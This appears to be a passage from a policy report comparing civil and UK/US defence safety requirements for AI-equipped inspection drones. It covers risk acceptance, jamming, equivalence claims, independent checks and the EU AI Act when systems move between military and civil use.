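Thirty planted errors are enough to detect a large decline in reviewers' correction rate. Reviewers who normally correct 90% of errors would correct fewer than 24 of the 30 only about 3% of the time. If their true rate had dropped to 60%, they would correct fewer than 24 about 98% of the time. A smaller decline, to 80% for example, would often go unnoticed in a single round.

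A new software version should first run silently, at least briefly, because its errors and the staff's response to them may differ from those seen with the old version. The Swedish team monitored its software throughout the trial and retrained it once when performance seemed to be slipping. The storm company could also withhold recommendations on one routine flight in ten, which would give its reviewers practice and show how well they still work without them.

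## How civil and defence requirements differ

Armed forces also use drones to inspect power lines and carry medical supplies, sometimes flying the same models as civil operators. Suppose an army engineer unit buys the same type of drone as the storm company to inspect a line that supplies a field hospital. The drone is unarmed, and its software looks for the same broken insulators. But the unit may fly it in a conflict area, where someone may try to bring it down, and the unit's own ministry decides whether the flight is safe enough.

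In the UK, the main rules for AI in a military drone come from the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers defence projects that include AI, but not low-risk everyday tools such as predictive text. The ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) adds guidance for military aircraft. In the United States, the Defense Department's general standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023.

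### Who and what the rules protect

SORA counts only deaths among people who take no part in the flight. The Military Aviation Authority also considers the risk to second parties, roughly the people who work around the drone. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to identify everyone an AI system could affect, including civilians and the ministry's own staff, and to assess the effect on each group.

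MIL-STD-882E also counts damage to property and the environment, and it puts a loss of $10 million or more in the same severity category as a death. A drone crash that blacked out a district could therefore be among the worst hazards in a US military assessment, while SORA would not count the damage.

Counting the risk to more groups means weighing one group's risk against another's. In an invented example, a lorry trip to a remote post has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing a soldier, and a supply drone has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing a villager under its route. The drone cuts expected deaths by nine-tenths, but it moves the danger from soldiers, who accepted some risk when they enlisted, to villagers, who did not. SORA ignores the lorry trips that the drone replaces. A commander should consider them, but the lower total does not settle whether the villagers should bear the risk.

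### When somebody attacks the drone

Civil safety evidence mostly concerns accidents. The Ministry of Defence expects risk analyses to cover both hostile and benign surroundings. It also requires security analyses to consider poisoned training data and inputs that an adversary has designed to mislead the software.

A clean flight record is much less useful when there is an adversary. A drone might lose its satellite position by accident once in 1,000 flights, but an enemy with a jammer beside the power line can cause the same failure on every flight there, and in every drone at once. Thousands of flights without a jammer nearby do not show how often that will happen. The unit needs tests of how strong a jamming signal the drone can tolerate and what it does when the signal is stronger.

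Civil operators face attacks too. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that an energy network under sustained cyber pressure is already open to similar kinds of attack as a military command system. Yet the EU's version of SORA has no detailed cybersecurity requirements.

The fallback may also have to differ. The Ministry of Defence asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", meaning it keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well. When the storm company's drone loses its position, landing promptly in a field is usually best. If the army's drone does the same, an enemy may capture its pictures, or soldiers may risk their lives to fetch it. The unit might let the drone keep flying and navigate by its motion sensors. It would gradually drift off course, which may be tolerable over empty ground but not beside houses.

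### When the mission matters more than the risk

SORA makes no extra allowance for urgent flights, but the Ministry of Defence accepts that teams may sometimes have to trade ethical risks against operational effectiveness and military requirements. For example, if the field hospital is losing power, the unit might ask to use damage-detection software that nobody has tested in snow. Each of the Ministry's organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that teams identify and manage the risks of such trade-offs.

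This provision has limits. The ministry requires teams to halt a system safely if its ethical risks are unacceptable, for example if the system is already causing severe harm. For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority still expects the risk to life to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. But the organisation that wants the mission also judges how important it is, like a hospital that decides whether its own blood delivery is urgent.

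### Who may accept the remaining risk

An electricity company cannot accept more risk on behalf of villagers than the aviation authority allows. In defence, people inside the Ministry of Defence decide whether to accept the risk, and greater risks need approval from more senior people. The ministry also requires an ethical risk rating for each use of AI, based on the likelihood and severity of harm.

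| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation concerned, such as the Army |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

An unarmed inspection drone would probably get one of the lower ratings. The ministry gives special attention to AI in weapons and in "novel and contentious applications", so the rating could rise if the drone also filmed people's homes in a conflict area.

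The rating depends on the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. A team that overestimates how well its runtime monitor works will therefore underestimate how senior the approver needs to be, so the people most likely to question the monitor may never see the case.

MIL-STD-882E applies a similar principle to safety risks. Engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability over an item's life, and the result determines who must accept the risk. The table uses the standard's example probabilities for a fatal accident.

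| Chance of a death in one drone's service life | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The top acquisition official of the service or agency |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The program manager |

A user representative must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. Since late 2025, the Defense Department has been replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, so the titles may change.

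A drone that just meets JARUS's civil target of one death per million flight hours and flies 500 hours in its life has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing somebody, which MIL-STD-882E classes as a serious risk. If it flies 1,500 hours, the chance is about 1 in 670, and the risk is classed as high. A drone that meets the civil target could therefore need approval from one of the most senior officials in US military procurement. However, that official could also approve a drone 100 times as dangerous, because the standard sets no upper limit on risk.

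### Matching the method the drone replaces

The Ministry of Defence requires clear performance targets for AI components. Teams must show that a component meets its targets, with confidence that matches the risk if it fails. JSP 936 contains no scale like SORA's SAIL, so each team has to decide how much confidence is enough and justify its choice.

Where AI replaces an existing method, the team must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may be able to argue that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE). For example, the ministry says that when AI plans vehicle routes, the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned them.

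A system can match the old method overall and still be worse at part of the task. The next table shows an invented trial in which a foot patrol and a drone each look for 100 defects.

| | Defects in the trial | Found on foot | Found by drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken insulators | 80 | 64 | 76 |
| Missing retaining pins | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 84 |

The drone finds more defects in total than the patrol, but it fails to detect 12 of the 20 missing pins, while the patrol fails to detect 4. If a missing pin could drop a conductor onto a road, the drone is arguably the worse inspection method. The ministry does not specify how to weigh such gains and losses, so the team should compare the methods for each dangerous type of defect as well as overall.

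The old method can also be a low standard. Human inspectors miss many cracks, so software that only matched them would count as equivalent but could fall well short of the usual 90% detection target. But GALE can account for dangers that SORA leaves out, such as injuries to soldiers who patrol on foot. If a soldier is injured on one patrol in 2,000, the unit would need about 6,000 drone flights without an injury to show with 95% confidence that the drone is no worse. It would also need reliable records of past patrols, which it may not have.

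### Civil methods in military aviation

The Military Aviation Authority accepts SORA as a valid way to assess risk to life for drones that do not need full certification. For the safety of AI, it refers developers to civil sources, including EASA's guidance, York's AMLAS method and the objectives from SASWG. Much of the storm company's safety argument could therefore follow the same outline in military service.

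The authority advises designers to make AI components less critical where practical, for example by using a conventional monitor to limit what the whole aircraft can do. On the army's drone, learned software could choose a landing place while ordinary software kept the drone away from houses. For early uses of machine learning, the authority also recommends models that stay fixed after training, and it warns that systems that adapt during flight would be hard to certify for safety functions.

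The authority is cautious partly because nobody can test AI in all foreseeable conditions. It therefore does not regard testing as a substitute for sound development, which is also hard to show for learned software. Keeping the AI component away from critical functions avoids some of this difficulty.

Jamming makes the advice harder to follow. If an enemy blocks satellite positioning, software that recognises landmarks in camera images may be the best remaining way to navigate, so the learned component becomes critical. The authority also suggests manual overrides and kill switches for some systems. These are sensible safeguards against accidents, but an enemy could block or imitate the signal, so the unit would have to protect the safeguards as well as the drone.

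### How US policy covers AI testing

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the US rules for buying military software, using AI for targeting as its test case. It finds explicit support for testing in the required test strategy and in guidance from the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which together give programmes direction on stating performance as probabilities and describing the conditions in which the system works. For an inspection drone, this could mean specifying how often it must find a broken insulator, and up to what wind speed.

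Policy is less complete for the period after purchase. The analysis rates lifecycle management only partly supported because the rules do not fully specify how to detect declining performance or when to retrain a model. It gives human oversight the same rating because the department's accountability principles are not yet part of standard reviews or decision criteria. The engineer unit could therefore have a detailed test plan before buying the drone but little guidance on when to stop relying on it.

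*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes an approach for the Defense Department in which developers write an assurance plan at the start. The plan covers the system's whole life, including how they will maintain assurance during operation. The framework is also meant to speed up the introduction of AI by making the requirements clear. That could work if developers learn early which tests they need, but they would get no extra time to run them.

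### Who checks the evidence, and what the public sees

The storm company's aviation authority is independent of the company. The Military Aviation Authority regulates the Ministry of Defence's drones but belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the ministry. JSP 936 adds some separation within projects by having a separate team verify a model's performance with its own data. The ministry also recommends independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects.

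Independence helps only if the checkers have enough expertise. In the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), officials describe their work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". Across the reports from the ministry's organisations, the biggest challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified people, and ONR found a similar shortage in the nuclear industry. Civil checks are not always more independent than defence ones. For its farmland flight at SAIL II, the storm company only declares that it meets many of the objectives, so the army's drone could receive closer outside scrutiny.

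Defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI from outside suppliers must provide the same level of assurance as AI that the Ministry of Defence develops itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). Enforcing this requires suitable contracts, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the duty to monitor AI in service has not yet become a concrete contract requirement.

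The Ministry of Defence wants as much transparency as security allows. It has published JSP 936 and a summary of how its organisations apply JSP 936, but the summary does not assess individual systems. In July 2025, the toolkit for rating ethical risks was still not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026 includes templates for model cards, which are short documents that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits.

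People living under a civil drone's flight path may not see much more of its safety evidence than those living under a military drone's. The operator sends its Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) portfolio to the aviation authority and may keep its operating figures private, as companies running driverless vehicles have done. However, a civil operator usually cannot cite national security to withhold test results.

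### Whether defence standards are stricter

Comparing civil and defence requirements does not support the common claim that defence standards are stricter as a general rule, or the claim that armed forces may do what they like in the name of the mission. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, makes a version of the first claim, writing that national security systems must meet a "higher threshold of robustness, security, and compliance" because tolerance for error is low.

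| Issue | Which side usually demands more |
|---|---|
| People and property to protect | Defence |
| Limit on the risk that anyone may accept | Civil |
| Protection against deliberate attack | Defence |
| Continuing the mission after a failure | Defence, although it may accept more risk to do so |
| Independent checks | Civil for riskier flights, with little difference for simple ones |
| Openness to the public | Civil, by a small margin |

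Civil and defence requirements overlap. The Ministry of Defence tells programmes to adopt civil standards where possible and to consult military ones for the "military delta", the extra demands of military use. An army inspection drone would need the same software version control, measurement of missed defects and battery checks as a civil one. But the ministry's JSP 936 lets teams tailor requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that its drone "complies with JSP 936" without knowing which requirements the team changed.

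### When a drone moves between civil and military use

When a UK defence team buys a civil drone that contains AI, the Ministry of Defence requires the team to identify how military conditions differ from those the drone was built for, and to test how much performance falls. For example, software that finds 95% of broken insulators in ordinary weather might find far fewer if jamming stops the drone from holding its position beside the pole. Sofia and colleagues see such testing as the main task in adapting civil technology for defence, because most civil developers did not plan for an enemy.

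Moving a system from defence to civil use can bring it under new law. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Under the Act's *Recital 24*, the exclusion no longer applies once someone uses the system for another purpose, even temporarily. The table applies this to damage-detection software in an EU country.

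| Use of the software | Does the AI Act cover it? | Who must ensure compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the army buys and uses it | No | Nobody under the Act |
| The army uses it to help an electricity company after a storm | Yes, for that use | The army, unless the software already complies |
| The supplier sells it to the army and to electricity companies | Yes, but the army's own military use stays outside | The supplier |
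| The army buys civil software for military use | Not for the military use | Nobody under the Act for that use |

Even if the software falls within the Act's scope, whether it is high-risk depends on whether it acts as a safety component. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding.

In a disaster, the army would have no time to produce the documents after the company called. In urgent cases, such as when life or important infrastructure needs protection, the Act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into service for a limited period before the usual assessment is complete. An army that expects to help after storms could instead prepare a compliant version in advance.

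The exclusion may also be less useful to suppliers than it seems. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that suppliers serving both markets would have to develop one version that complies with the Act and another that does not. She doubts that a version built only to avoid the Act would be profitable. CNAS's *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024) also predicts that the Act will affect military innovation, because so much AI has both civil and military uses. For software that detects broken insulators, a single version that meets the civil rules would probably be cheaper than two.

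### Which military evidence can be reused

A test result comes from testing one version of a system under particular conditions, with particular cases and measurements. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that the result supports a claim about real use only as far as all of these match that use. An electricity company that takes over the army's drones can use the same reasoning to decide which evidence to keep.

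| Military evidence | Use in a civil approval |
|---|---|
| Bench tests of motors, batteries and the parachute | Reusable if the parts and their versions are the same |
| Jamming tests | Reusable, and stronger than most civil evidence on lost positioning |
| Proofs about the runtime monitor | Reusable if the software and the required behaviour are unchanged |
| Flight hours without loss of control | Reusable only for similar flights |
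| Detection rates for damaged components | Needs a new trial on the company's own type of line |
| Ground and air risk assessment | Needs new work for the civil route |
| A senior officer's acceptance of the risk | Not reusable |

An officer's signature shows that somebody with the right authority thought the mission justified the risk, which may still have been high. The officer was not deciding for the villagers in the storm company's case.

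The proofs need to be checked carefully because the drone's fallback behaviour may have changed. A proof that the drone always continues its mission after losing track of its position would count against it in a civil safety case that requires prompt landing. The company would need a new proof for the new behaviour and new tests showing that the drone can land without hitting anyone.

Some military flight hours may also be too unlike the planned civil flights to count as evidence. Suppose the army flew 6,000 hours without losing control of a drone. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is then below 1 in 2,000 hours with 95% confidence. If 5,000 of those hours were over an empty training area in calm weather, only the other 1,000 may resemble the company's flights, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 330 hours. Those 1,000 hours are also 2,000 short of the UK's minimum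 for functional testing at SAIL III. The company would need about nine months to make up the difference at seven and a half flight hours a day.

Secrecy can make otherwise suitable evidence unusable. The Ministry of Defence requires a model trained on classified data to carry at least the same classification as the data. The supplier may therefore be unable to show good test results to a civil regulator or a customer, or even to supply the model. It could train another model on open data, but that model would need its own tests.

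A drone that the Military Aviation Authority assessed with SORA should be the easiest to transfer to civil use, because the civil authority will recognise the structure of the argument. The supplier can help by separating the general evidence about the drone from the details of military missions. If one secret report contains both, the supplier may have to repeat tests that the army has already paid for.

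### Who supervises the move to civil use

Critics argue that the AI Act's checks come too late for military systems. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi points out that once a system reaches the civil market, regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected data and trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military training data may not meet civil standards. No EU institution has the authority to track AI systems from EU-funded defence projects after the projects end.

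Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that military AI is still governed, because procurement, certification and operating standards are "de facto mandatory". Besliu reports that the US Chief Digital and AI Office supervises defence systems centrally, but Gambula argues that sovereignty prevents the EU from doing the same. National authorities can instead adopt common European frameworks, although each country makes the final decision. A European Commission spokesperson described the European Defence Fund as only a research and development instrument.

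Military systems have rules, as Gambula rightly says, but those rules may not produce the evidence a civil regulator needs. An army can certify that a drone works in a conflict area without recording whether its training pictures included the insulators on an electricity company's line. The critics' main examples involve surveillance and facial recognition, which pose a greater danger to civilians than software that looks for broken insulators. But their point about missing records applies to both, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a training set's history years later. It is cheapest to fix this when the army buys the system, by requiring the supplier to keep records of the data and tests in a form that a civil regulator could later inspect.
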